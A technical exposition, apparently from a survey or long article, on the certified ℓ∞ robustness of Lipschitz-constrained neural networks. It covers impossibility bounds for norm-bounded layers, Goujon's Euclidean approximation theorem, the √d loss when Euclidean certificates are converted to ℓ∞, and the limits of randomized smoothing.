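A second theorem is about approximating order statistics, the functions that return the k-th largest entry of a vector. They are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm because changing every entry by at most ε changes the k-th largest by at most ε. When all the entries are 0 or 1, the k-th largest is 1 exactly when at least k entries are 1, so each order statistic extends a Boolean threshold function to real inputs. For example, the maximum extends OR and the minimum extends AND. Apart from the constant functions, thresholds are the only symmetric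 Boolean functions that never go from 1 to 0 when an input goes from 0 to 1.

On at least one of the d pairs, a network with a single output changes by at most 1/d while the order statistic changes by 1. The errors at the two ends add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so for d ≥ 2 every standard Lipschitz network has an error of at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

somewhere on the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. The constant function 1/2 ignores its input altogether and has an error of 1/2.

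An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For OR with that many inputs, a standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius of at most 1/1568, or about 0.0006, compared with 0.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The network's maximum radius is about a sixth of one step on the 256-level grey scale, and the usual MNIST perturbation budget of 0.3 is about 470 times as large. When the network approximates the maximum of 784 numbers, its worst error is at least 0.4994, hardly better than that of the constant function.

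### How tight the bounds are

Neither bound can be improved. For the k-th largest entry, Zhang and colleagues give the function

f(x) = 1/2 + (x₁ + … + x_d − k + 1/2)/d,

whose error never exceeds 1/2 − 1/(2d) on the cube. It is again affine, a shifted average of the inputs.

The construction for classification uses a single layer whose activation is tailored to the Boolean function. The average of d zeros and ones is always one of 0, 1/d, 2/d, …, 1. The activation equals 1/(2d) at averages where the label is 1 and −1/(2d) where it is 0, and is linear in between. Neighbouring averages are 1/d apart and the activation changes by at most 1/d between them, so its slope never exceeds 1. If the activation's output is the score for label 1 and its negative is the score for label 0, every example has a margin of 1/d and a certified radius of 1/(2d). The best certificate for parity is therefore as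 good as the one for OR, although the activation for parity has to switch sign between every two neighbouring averages.

A small dataset can produce the limit. For OR, the d + 1 points consisting of the all-zeros vector and the d vectors with a single 1 are enough, and for AND, so are the all-ones vector and the d vectors with a single 0. For majority, the original proof uses a dataset that grows exponentially with d. With 20 inputs, it contains all 352,716 corners with nine or ten ones. Zhang and colleagues also show that, for any non-constant symmetric function, a dataset of at most d + 1 points limits the radius to 1/d, which is twice the original bound.

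A slightly different choice of points keeps the original 1/(2d). The first d − q pairs match a corner that has q ones with each corner obtained by switching on one of its zeros. The other q pairs match one of these new corners with each corner obtained by switching off one of the q inputs that were on at the start. Each input changes in exactly one of the d pairs, and the pairs contain d + 1 distinct points, so 21 examples suffice for majority with 20 inputs. The four points used above for three inputs come from the same construction.

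The limit on the certified radius depends on how many inputs affect the label, not on the total number of inputs, d. If the label equals x₁, the scores x₁ and 1 − x₁ certify a radius of 1/2 however many other inputs there are. If the label is the OR of r of the d inputs, the limit is 1/(2r). Zhang and colleagues point out that symmetry isn't essential. The limit is of order 1/d whenever there are pairs of corners with different labels such that no input accounts for more than a share of order 1/d of all the changes between paired corners.

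### The role of the affine layers

Anil and colleagues attributed the weakness of norm-bounded networks to activations that shrink the gradient. The absolute value does not shrink the gradient, but networks that use it still have an error of at least 1/4 when approximating the maximum of two numbers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preserving the gradient is not enough. They trace the problem to the affine layers, which cannot carry out basic logical operations when their norms are bounded.

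The proof supports this explanation. An affine unit has to divide a total weight of 1 among its inputs before the activation is applied. To compute OR, it would have to respond at full strength to each input on its own, which requires a weight of 1 on every input. An elementwise activation receives only the weighted sum, so it can change the response to that sum but can't increase one input's weight at the points where the others don't matter.

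The lemma also shows how large the layerwise bound must be to compute the maximum. If the bound is K instead of 1, the total output change can be K times as large. The maximum changes by d in total over the d pairs that each switch on a single input, so K must be at least d. This holds for every elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation, even if the networks only approximate the maximum arbitrarily closely. When d is a power of two, the absolute value achieves K = d. The two-unit network from the start of this section can compute the maximum of two inputs at a time, and the results can be combined in the same way until one value remains. This takes log₂ d rounds, each of which doubles the layerwise bound.

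With two or more inputs, even three-piece spline activations do not remove the limit under the ℓ∞ constraint. Goujon's theorem shows that the limit is specific to this norm. One way to avoid it is to let a single unit compare several inputs directly, as sorting activations and ℓ∞-distance neurons do.

### Certificates and true robustness

The theorem limits the radius that a network can certify from its margin. The true robust radius may be far larger. Take the tournament network for d inputs and halve the output of every round, so that it satisfies the constraint and computes max(x)/d. As the score for label 1, use

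(max(x) − 1/2)/d,

and use its negative for label 0. The network predicts 1 exactly when the largest input exceeds 1/2, and on the OR dataset its true robust radius is 1/2, the best possible. Its margin is only 1/d, so the certificate is 1/(2d). With 1,024 inputs, the network is robust to changes of up to 0.5 but certifies less than 0.0005.

The tournament network's true Lipschitz constant is 1/d. Anyone who knew this could recover the full radius by dividing the margin by 1/d instead of by the layerwise bound of 1. The theorem therefore applies only to networks certified through the product of their layers' norms.

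The approximation theorem is also about the worst input, so it does not rule out a very small average error. Zhang and colleagues show that the error extends over a region around a corner where it is at least 1/4. Within a distance of 1/10 of that corner, the network and the order statistic each change by at most 1/10, so the error is still at least 1/20. This region contains a cube with sides of length 1/10, but in high dimensions such a cube is a tiny share of the input cube, 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ for 784 inputs. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the largest of 784 is almost always close to 1, and the constant function 1 approximates it with an average error of only 1/785.

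### From Boolean data to images

Zhang and colleagues connect the theorem to real data through MNIST, whose pixels are almost all nearly black or nearly white. They write that standard Lipschitz networks do badly even on AND and OR, so the networks' poor results on real datasets are unsurprising. The talk makes the stronger claim that the theorem explains the networks' failure on MNIST.

Images of different classes tend to be far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, as Huster and colleagues' measurements showed, so one half of the analogy holds up well. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between the closest two training images with different labels and found 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

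These distances between training images of different classes allow a certified radius of half their size at every training image. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that a 1-Lipschitz network can achieve this radius by computing nearest-neighbour scores. The radius is about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.106, or 27/255, for CIFAR-10, both above the usual perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues found that test images were also at least 0.812 from training images of other classes for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR-10. But the nearest-neighbour margin at a test image is this distance minus the distance to the nearest training image of the right class, which may be just as large.

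The limit of 1/(2d) comes from pairs of examples that have different labels but differ in only one input. Changing one pixel of a handwritten digit practically never turns it into another digit, and images of different digits usually differ in many pixels.

The lemma also applies to MNIST images. We pair images of one digit with images of another and compute each pixel's average absolute difference over the pairs. The same steps as before show that a standard Lipschitz network cannot classify all these images with a margin above the largest of these averages. The largest average is 1/d for the Boolean pairs. It is far above 1/784 for zeros and ones, because a pixel in the centre is usually dark in one digit and bright in the other. Other pairs may give a stricter limit, but the figure of 0.0006 does not apply to MNIST.

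The underfitting that Huster and colleagues observed on MNIST is consistent with the theorem, but their networks used ReLUs, which have a separate limit in this norm, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effects of the two limits.

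## Do networks bounded in the Euclidean norm have the same limit?

Networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 do not have this limit. Such a network can compute the maximum of two numbers exactly if its activation is the absolute value. Even with plain ReLUs, it can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm arbitrarily closely. The difference comes from rotations, which preserve Euclidean length but can increase the ℓ∞ norm.

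### Computing the maximum with a rotation

In the ℓ∞ norm, the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2

gave a network with a layerwise bound of 2. For the spectral norm, Neumayer and colleagues split the factor 1/2 evenly between the two layers. The first layer computes

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2  and  v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The activation keeps u and replaces v with |v|. The second layer then returns

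(u + |v|)/√2 = max(x₁, x₂)  and  (u − |v|)/√2 = min(x₁, x₂).

Both layers use the same matrix, a rotation by 45° with one axis flipped. It preserves Euclidean length, so its spectral norm and the layerwise Euclidean bound are both 1. But it maps (1, 1) to (√2, 0), which increases the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to √2. Each row has an absolute sum of √2, so the matrix's ℓ∞ operator norm is √2 and the bound for the two layers together is √2 · √2 = 2.

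The gap grows with the number of inputs. For the tournament network that finds the largest of 1,024 numbers, the layerwise bound is 1 in the Euclidean norm and 1,024 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The limit on certificates also disappears in the Euclidean norm. For the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), labeled by OR, consider the scores s/√2 and −s/√2, where s = max(x₁, x₂) − 1/2. This pair of scores is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and has a margin of 1/√2 at every point, which certifies a Euclidean radius of 1/2. No larger radius is possible, because the points with different labels are 1 apart.

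### Why mixing coordinates is costly in ℓ∞

A linear isometry is a linear map that preserves the norm of every vector. Every rotation is a linear isometry in the Euclidean norm, but in the ℓ∞ norm, the linear isometries of a space onto itself can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

To see this, take the vector with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by this vector gives the matrix's j-th column, so to preserve the vector's norm, some row must have a weight of 1 or −1 in that column. All other weights in that row must be zero, or the absolute values in the row would sum to more than 1. A square matrix has just enough rows for one such row per coordinate. A wider layer can have extra rows that mix coordinates, such as (1/2, 1/2), but such a row passes on only half of a change in either coordinate.

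The proof for the maximum in the ℓ∞ norm also depends on this geometry. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, which doesn't change the ∞-norm because that norm is a sum of absolute values. The spectral norm, however, depends on the signs. Without its minus sign, the matrix above has a spectral norm of √2 instead of 1. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights in both layers gives each input a sensitivity of 1, which is what the maximum needs. In the ℓ∞ norm, the two sensitivities could add up to at most 1.

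The norm also affects how expressive activations are relative to each other. The MaxMin activation takes two numbers and returns the larger and the smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive under spectral-norm constraints, but that in the ℓ∞ norm MaxMin networks can represent strictly more functions than absolute-value networks.

### Residual networks

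ReLU networks are a harder case, because they cannot represent |x| exactly under either constraint. One way around this is to change the architecture. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Brau and colleagues give an example of a 1-Lipschitz block,

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ relu(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The correction is a step down the gradient of a convex function, and the factor 2/‖W‖² is the largest step size that guarantees that the block never increases Euclidean distances.

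With one input, the block computes x − 2 relu(x) = −|x| when W = 1 and b = 0, and a sign flip gives |x|. With two inputs, the block sorts them when W = (1, −1) and b = 0, by swapping them whenever x₁ is larger than x₂.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that residual networks built from such gradient steps can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded domain, if width and depth are allowed to grow. The networks can represent piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz functions exactly. Murari and colleagues also extended the approximation result to networks with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual blocks.

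Their proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for Lipschitz functions. By this theorem, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions comes arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on the domain if it meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member must take those values at those points.

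This argument fails for several outputs in the Euclidean norm. The maps x ↦ (x, 0) and x ↦ (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz, but for positive x their coordinatewise maximum is (x, x), which changes √2 times as fast as x. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown.

### Goujon's theorem

Goujon settled the question a month later for ReLU networks without residual connections. Let f be a map that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, with a closed, bounded set of inputs and any number of outputs. For every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network with spectral norms of at most 1 whose output stays within a Euclidean distance of ε from f on the whole set. Conversely, every limit of such networks is 1-Lipschitz, so they can approximate only the 1-Lipschitz maps to any accuracy. Goujon developed the construction with help from a large language model and checked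 the proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

The theorem also implies that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 are universal approximators, a question Zhang and colleagues left open in 2022. MaxMin returns relu(t) as the larger of t and 0, so a MaxMin network can reproduce any ReLU network without increasing the norms of its layers. Networks with three-piece spline activations are also universal approximators under this bound, because these splines include the ReLU.

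### How the proof works

The proof first reduces the problem to finitely many samples xᵢ with values yᵢ = f(xᵢ). Because f and the network are both 1-Lipschitz, a network that is accurate at closely spaced samples is accurate everywhere.

The network then has to move every xᵢ to yᵢ. Goujon gives the inputs and outputs separate coordinates, so sample i starts at (xᵢ, 0) and should end at (0, yᵢ). In between, it is at (a·xᵢ, b·yᵢ), where the pair (a, b) turns from (1, 0) towards (0, 1).

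Each step is a proximal map. For a convex function φ, this map sends a point v to the point u that minimizes

φ(u) + ‖u − v‖²/2.

It moves points towards lower values of φ but makes long moves expensive. Proximal maps satisfy a stricter condition than being 1-Lipschitz. If Δ is the difference between two points before the step and Δ′ the difference after it, then

‖Δ′‖² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩,

where the right-hand side is the inner product. A single step from (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ) would make Δ′ perpendicular to Δ, so the inner product would be zero and all the samples would have to collapse to one point.

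Smaller turns cost much less. If a step turns a difference by an angle θ and multiplies its length by s, the condition becomes s² ≤ s · cos θ, so s can be as large as cos θ. Goujon divides the quarter turn into J steps of angle π/(2J). The samples end at (0, c·yᵢ) with

c = cos(π/(2J))ᴶ ≥ 1 − π²/(8J).

With one step, c is 0. It rises to 1/2 with two steps, about 0.883 with ten, and about 0.988 with a hundred, which is a loss of 1.2%. Each step loses a fraction of about θ²/2, so doubling the number of steps cuts the loss per step to a quarter and the total loss to about half.

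For each step, Goujon constructs a suitable φ as the maximum of affine functions, one for each sample. A proximal map sends v to u exactly when v − u is a slope of φ at u. The affine function for sample i therefore has the sample's old position minus its new position as its slope. It must also be the highest of the affine functions at the new position. It exceeds the one for sample j there by a non-negative multiple of

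‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

which is never negative because f is 1-Lipschitz.

To turn the proximal map into a network, Goujon approximates it by a projection, which sends a point to the nearest point of a convex set. The set consists of all points on or above the graph of δφ, where δ is a small positive number. The squared distance from (v, −1/δ), a point far below the graph, to the point of the graph above z is

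‖z − v‖² + 2φ(z) + δ²φ(z)² + 1/δ².

The third term vanishes as δ shrinks. The last is a constant, and the first two together are twice the quantity that the proximal map minimizes.

The set above the graph is an intersection of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Projecting onto one half-space after another leads to a point in the intersection, but not always the one nearest the starting point. So the network mixes a little of the starting point back in after each pass. With enough passes and a small enough share of the starting point, the result comes arbitrarily close to the nearest point.

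A ReLU network can project onto a single half-space exactly. Suppose the half-space consists of all z with ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ β, where u has length 1. The network rotates the space until u lies along a coordinate axis, cuts that coordinate off at β and rotates back. The cut-off is

min(t, β) = β − relu(β − t).

The layers leave every other coordinate t unchanged by computing it as relu(t + B) − B, with B large enough that t + B is never negative on the bounded domain. Each of these layers has spectral norm at most 1, so errors from earlier steps don't grow.

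This projection is where the construction would fail in the ℓ∞ norm. Projecting onto the half-plane x₁ ≤ x₂ leaves a point alone if it is already there and otherwise replaces both coordinates by their average. The second output is therefore

max(x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2),

which is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. It rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (0, 1) and by 1/2 between (0, 0) and (1, 0). The total is 3/2, but a standard Lipschitz network can change by at most 1 in total over these two pairs, so it cannot even approximate this projection.

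### What the theorem leaves out

Goujon's theorem sets no limit on width or depth, and the construction needs a lot of both. Each of the J steps makes several passes, and each pass projects onto one half-space per sample, plus one more. With a hundred steps, ten passes per step and a thousand samples, the network has about a million ReLU layers. The number of samples needed to cover the domain also grows exponentially with the input dimension.

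The networks can approximate functions like |x| closely, but not represent them exactly. On the interval from −1 to 1, the shrinkage over a hundred steps adds an error of about 0.012, and the other errors can be made as small as desired. The ℓ∞ constraint forces an error of at least 1/4 on the same interval.

Anil and colleagues' ReLU networks fit a cone poorly. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to the cone, but not that training will find good weights. The poor fit must therefore come from the networks' limited size, their training or both.

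### Norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

For the ℓp norms with p between 2 and ∞, it is an open question whether networks with norm-bounded layers and elementwise activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Such networks with ReLU activations cannot represent |x| exactly, but the Euclidean case shows that approximation may still be possible.

The 45° rotation gives some idea of what happens in between. Its norm as a map in ℓp is 2^(1/2 − 1/p), so the two-layer network for the maximum has a layerwise bound of

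2^(1 − 2/p).

The bound is 1 for p = 2, about 1.41 for p = 4, about 1.74 for p = 10 and 2 for ℓ∞. It rises gradually, but these values are for only one network, and a larger one might do better.

Neither of the two main proofs carries over directly. Goujon's construction uses rotations, and the 45° rotation has a norm above 1 for p > 2. Zhang and colleagues' proof replaces weights with their absolute values, which can increase a matrix's norm for any finite p.

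For large p, however, the ℓ∞ result still restricts small networks. If a layer has n inputs and a p-norm of at most 1, its ∞-norm is at most n^(1/p). The maximum of two numbers needs a layerwise bound of at least 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. A network with L layers that have n₁, …, n_L inputs can therefore compute it only if

log₂ n₁ + … + log₂ n_L ≥ p.

The two-layer network above has two inputs per layer, so the sum is 2, just enough for p = 2. For p = 100, a network with 1,024 units in each hidden layer needs at least eleven layers. A large enough network can meet this condition for any finite p, so the condition does not rule out the maximum.

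Zhang and colleagues call the change between p = 2 and large p a "phase transition". At the time, the evidence for the Euclidean side came from experiments, but Goujon has since proved it. They also point to a similar change in randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantees deteriorate in high dimensions when p is above 2, and in the ℓ∞ norm it cannot certify useful radii much larger than 1/√d for d-dimensional inputs. Zhang and colleagues leave open why p affects the two methods so similarly. It is also unknown whether the limit for norm-bounded layers begins just above p = 2, at some larger value, or only at p = ∞.

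## What is lost when a Euclidean certificate is converted to ℓ∞?

Networks with Euclidean norm bounds avoid the representational limit, so one could train such a network and convert its certificates to the ℓ∞ norm. The conversion is always valid, but it divides the certified radius by the square root of the number of input dimensions. For the small images in CIFAR-10, this is a factor of about 55.

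### The factor √d

If no input value changes by more than ε, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most

√(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

A perturbation that changes every value by exactly ε has this length. Geometrically, the perturbations with ℓ∞ norm at most ε form a cube, and its corners lie at a distance of ε√d from the centre. A Euclidean certificate with radius r covers a ball, and the largest cube that fits inside this ball gives an ℓ∞ radius of

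r/√d.

For other ℓp norms with p > 2, the same reasoning gives a divisor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 at p = 2 and rises toward √d as p grows.

The converted radius may be much smaller than the classifier's true ℓ∞ radius, because there may be no adversarial examples near the corners. Linear classifiers show both extremes. If a classifier decides by the sign of the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary is the score's absolute value divided by ‖w‖₂, and the ℓ∞ distance is that value divided by |w₁| + … + |w_d|.

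A classifier for images with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1 might check only whether the first value exceeds 0.5. An image whose first value is 0.6 then lies 0.1 from the decision boundary in both norms. Converting the Euclidean radius of 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0018, which is less than half of one step on the 256-level colour scale and understates the true distance by the full factor of √3072 ≈ 55.

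A second classifier checks whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. If the average is 0.6, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers every value by 0.1. Its Euclidean length is 5.54, which is also the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Dividing by 55.4 gives 0.1, so the conversion is exact here.

For a nonlinear function, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the greatest length of the gradient, and the ℓ∞ constant is the greatest sum of absolute partial derivatives. The conversion loses little if the gradient is spread evenly over the inputs and a lot if a few inputs dominate. The maximum function is the worst case, since it depends on only one input at almost every point and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both norms.

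On the OR dataset from the impossibility proof, converting a Euclidean certificate gives a larger ℓ∞ radius than a standard ℓ∞-Lipschitz network can certify, but loses most of the achievable radius. With 784 inputs, as with two, a Euclidean network can certify a radius of 1/2, which for 784 inputs converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/56, or about 0.018. This is 28 times the 0.0006 that the standard network can certify, but 1/28 of the best possible ℓ∞ radius, 0.5.

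### Random networks

Neural networks with random weights resemble the averaging classifier. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with Gaussian weights, a single output and L hidden layers, as they might be at the start of training. They proved that if the layers are wide enough and all biases are zero, then with high probability the Lipschitz constants are of the order

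√d · √(ln(eL)) in the Euclidean norm and d · √(ln(eL)) in the ℓ∞ norm.

For these networks, the ratio of the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant to the Euclidean one is √d, up to a constant factor. No function can have a ratio above √d, so the networks are about as sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations as their Euclidean constants permit. Converting a Euclidean bound to ℓ∞ would therefore loosen it by at most a constant factor.

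A linear classifier whose d weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers illustrates the size of this constant. The weight vector has Euclidean length about √d, and its absolute values sum to about 0.8d, so the true ℓ∞ radius is only about 1.25 times the converted one.

For deep networks with nonzero biases, the upper and lower bounds of Dirksen and colleagues differ by a factor that grows with depth and width, so they determine the ratio less precisely. Their theorems also do not cover trained networks. Training can concentrate the gradient on a few inputs, and some very robust functions need a gradient like this. For example, the ℓ∞ distance to a stored image depends on only one colour value near almost every point.

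### Room between the classes

Huster and colleagues measured the distances between classes in both the Euclidean and ℓ∞ norms. For CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least a Euclidean distance of 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. This allows a certified Euclidean radius of half that, 2.29, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.041, or about 10.5/255. The ℓ∞ distances directly allow a radius of about 50/255, nearly five times as large.

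The two figures differ because they use different measures of the distance between images. The Euclidean distance between two images divided by √d is the root-mean-square difference between their colour values, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference. Two photographs may differ strongly in a few places and only moderately elsewhere, which makes the root-mean-square difference smaller than the largest one. An ℓ∞ classifier can use the largest difference, but a converted certificate can use only the root-mean-square difference.

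At the usual budget of 8/255, a converted certificate needs a Euclidean radius of about 1.74, three quarters of the 2.29 that the class distances allow. The training data therefore do not rule out such a certificate, but they leave little room for an imperfect classifier. A certificate computed directly in ℓ∞ needs only 16% of the radius available in that norm.

Conversion is even less favourable on MNIST. The Euclidean separation is 4.06, which allows a Euclidean radius of 2.03. This converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.073, whereas measuring the separation directly in ℓ∞ allows 0.49. Certifying the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 by conversion would need a Euclidean radius of 8.4, about four times what the Euclidean separation guarantees.

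### Converting the Euclidean benchmarks

Researchers usually test Euclidean Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, these convert to ℓ∞ radii of 0.65/255, 1.30/255 and 1.95/255, all well below the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the strongest results at these radii. Its networks combine length-preserving matrices with absolute values, as the Euclidean network for the maximum does. The table compares two LipNeXt networks with AOL, an older Euclidean architecture, and gives the share of test images that each network classifies correctly with a certificate of the stated radius. The training data for one of the LipNeXt networks also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

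| Euclidean radius | Converted ℓ∞ radius | AOL, 136M parameters | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | LipNeXt, 512M parameters, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 0 | 71.6% | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 64.0% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 | 56.4% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 49.0% | 43.3% | 55.8% |

An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires a Euclidean radius of about 111/255, slightly beyond the last row. If accuracy keeps falling at the same rate, the largest LipNeXt network would certify about 55% of the images at 2/255. The other architectures that Hu and colleagues list with synthetic data reach between 52.2% and 54.5% at 108/255, so the choice among them matters little here. Adding the synthetic images matters more, raising the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network from 43.3% to 54.9%.

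The tables contain no evidence of useful certificates at 8/255. The necessary Euclidean radius is 1.74, or 443/255, about four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. If certified accuracy kept falling at the rate between the last two rows, it would reach zero at an ℓ∞ radius of about 4.8/255 for the largest LipNeXt network and about 6.2/255 for AOL. These estimates are crude, since the decline may become less steep. One could also train a network to do better at larger radii by giving up accuracy at smaller ones. AOL shows this trade-off, since it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but a higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than the LipNeXt network trained without synthetic images.

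The conversion loses more on larger images. ImageNet classifiers commonly take 150,528 input values, for which √d is about 388. The best LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 1. At this image size, that converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way would require a Euclidean radius of about 12.2.

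### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, produces Euclidean certificates without any constraint on the weights of the underlying network, or base classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of winning a vote, the prediction keeps the same class within a Euclidean radius of

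(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.58, which converts to 2.7/255 for CIFAR-10.

As Brau and colleagues explain, this too is a margin certificate. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths even a very erratic base classifier, and Φ⁻¹ of each class probability has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the difference between two of these functions has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) by 2/σ gives the radius.

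No one can compute the class probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them by sampling. The certificate then holds only with a chosen level of confidence. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying an image this way also takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one.

### Could other noise avoid the factor?

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the decline with 1/√d occurs for all symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently and identically for each input value. Gaussian noise suits the Euclidean norm because it is the same in every direction, but replacing it with another noise of this kind to suit ℓ∞ would not avoid the decline.

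Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the input values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation there is σ√d rather than σd. An adversary who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd, without any cancellation. The attack therefore matches the noise once ε reaches about σ/√d. More precisely, for p₁ of at least 1/2, the ℓ∞ radius that a certificate can guarantee for all base classifiers with given p₁ and p₂ is at most

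σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this upper bound is about 7.1σ/√d, while the converted Gaussian certificate gives 2.3σ/√d. So at these probabilities, another noise distribution could improve the radius by at most a factor of about three, regardless of image size.

Uniform noise is much worse, even though it fills a cube, as the set of allowed ℓ∞ perturbations does. If each noise value lies between −b and b, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, so it shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. Shifting a high-dimensional cube slightly along its diagonal moves most of its volume outside the original cube, and a base classifier can give different outputs there.

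A different noise distribution could still help if base classifiers gave more consistent predictions under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by retraining networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of various shapes. At a fixed standard deviation, the shape had almost no effect on how often a network predicted its most common class.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to every noise distribution, including those with correlated noise across pixels. It considers smoothing that protects any base classifier against all ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε whenever the leading class is ahead by more than δ in probability. Such a guarantee requires that shifting the noise by any of these perturbations changes the probability of every event by at most δ. Otherwise, one could construct a base classifier for which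 the shift changes the outcome of the vote.

To hide a shift, the noise must vary over a distance at least comparable to the shift's length. When d is a power of two, there are d mutually perpendicular patterns made only of 1s and −1s. Multiplied by ε, each has an ℓ∞ norm of ε but a Euclidean length of ε√d. The noise must hide a shift along every one of these patterns, so it needs a variance of order ε²d in each of d perpendicular directions. Its total variance is then of order ε²d², or ε²d per pixel value. The typical noise in a pixel value must therefore grow like ε√d, as it does with Gaussian noise and a converted radius. Blum and colleagues conclude that this conversion is almost optimal among smoothing methods.

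With their constants, the average variance per input value must be at least

ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

At ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, this requires a standard deviation of at least 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for ImageNet, on a scale where colour values range from 0 to 1. The bound for CIFAR-10 is harmless, but the noise required for ImageNet would hide much of the image. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the actual requirement may be higher.

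In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived a similar limit from the geometry of normed spaces. They showed that a method that uses only how often each label occurs under noise cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of order 1/√d or more when d is large.

A fourth result, by Wu and colleagues in 2021, also contains the factor 1/√d but concerns the Euclidean radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates it as an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the bound is roughly 5σ. The Euclidean radius therefore need not shrink with dimension, and the ℓ∞ loss still comes from the conversion.

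### Ways around the smoothing limit

All these limits apply to certificates whose only information about the base classifier is its votes under noise. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more information could give larger certificates. Double sampling randomized smoothing gets more by also taking votes under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes it as the only method at the time with both proofs and a possible solution to the dimension problem. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images before smoothing.

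Higher resolution can also offset part of the loss. Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels lets a classifier average the copies and cancel much of the noise. The classifier can then tolerate a σ that grows in proportion to √d, which keeps the ℓ∞ radius constant. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels per side, doubled σ and obtained similar certified-accuracy curves.

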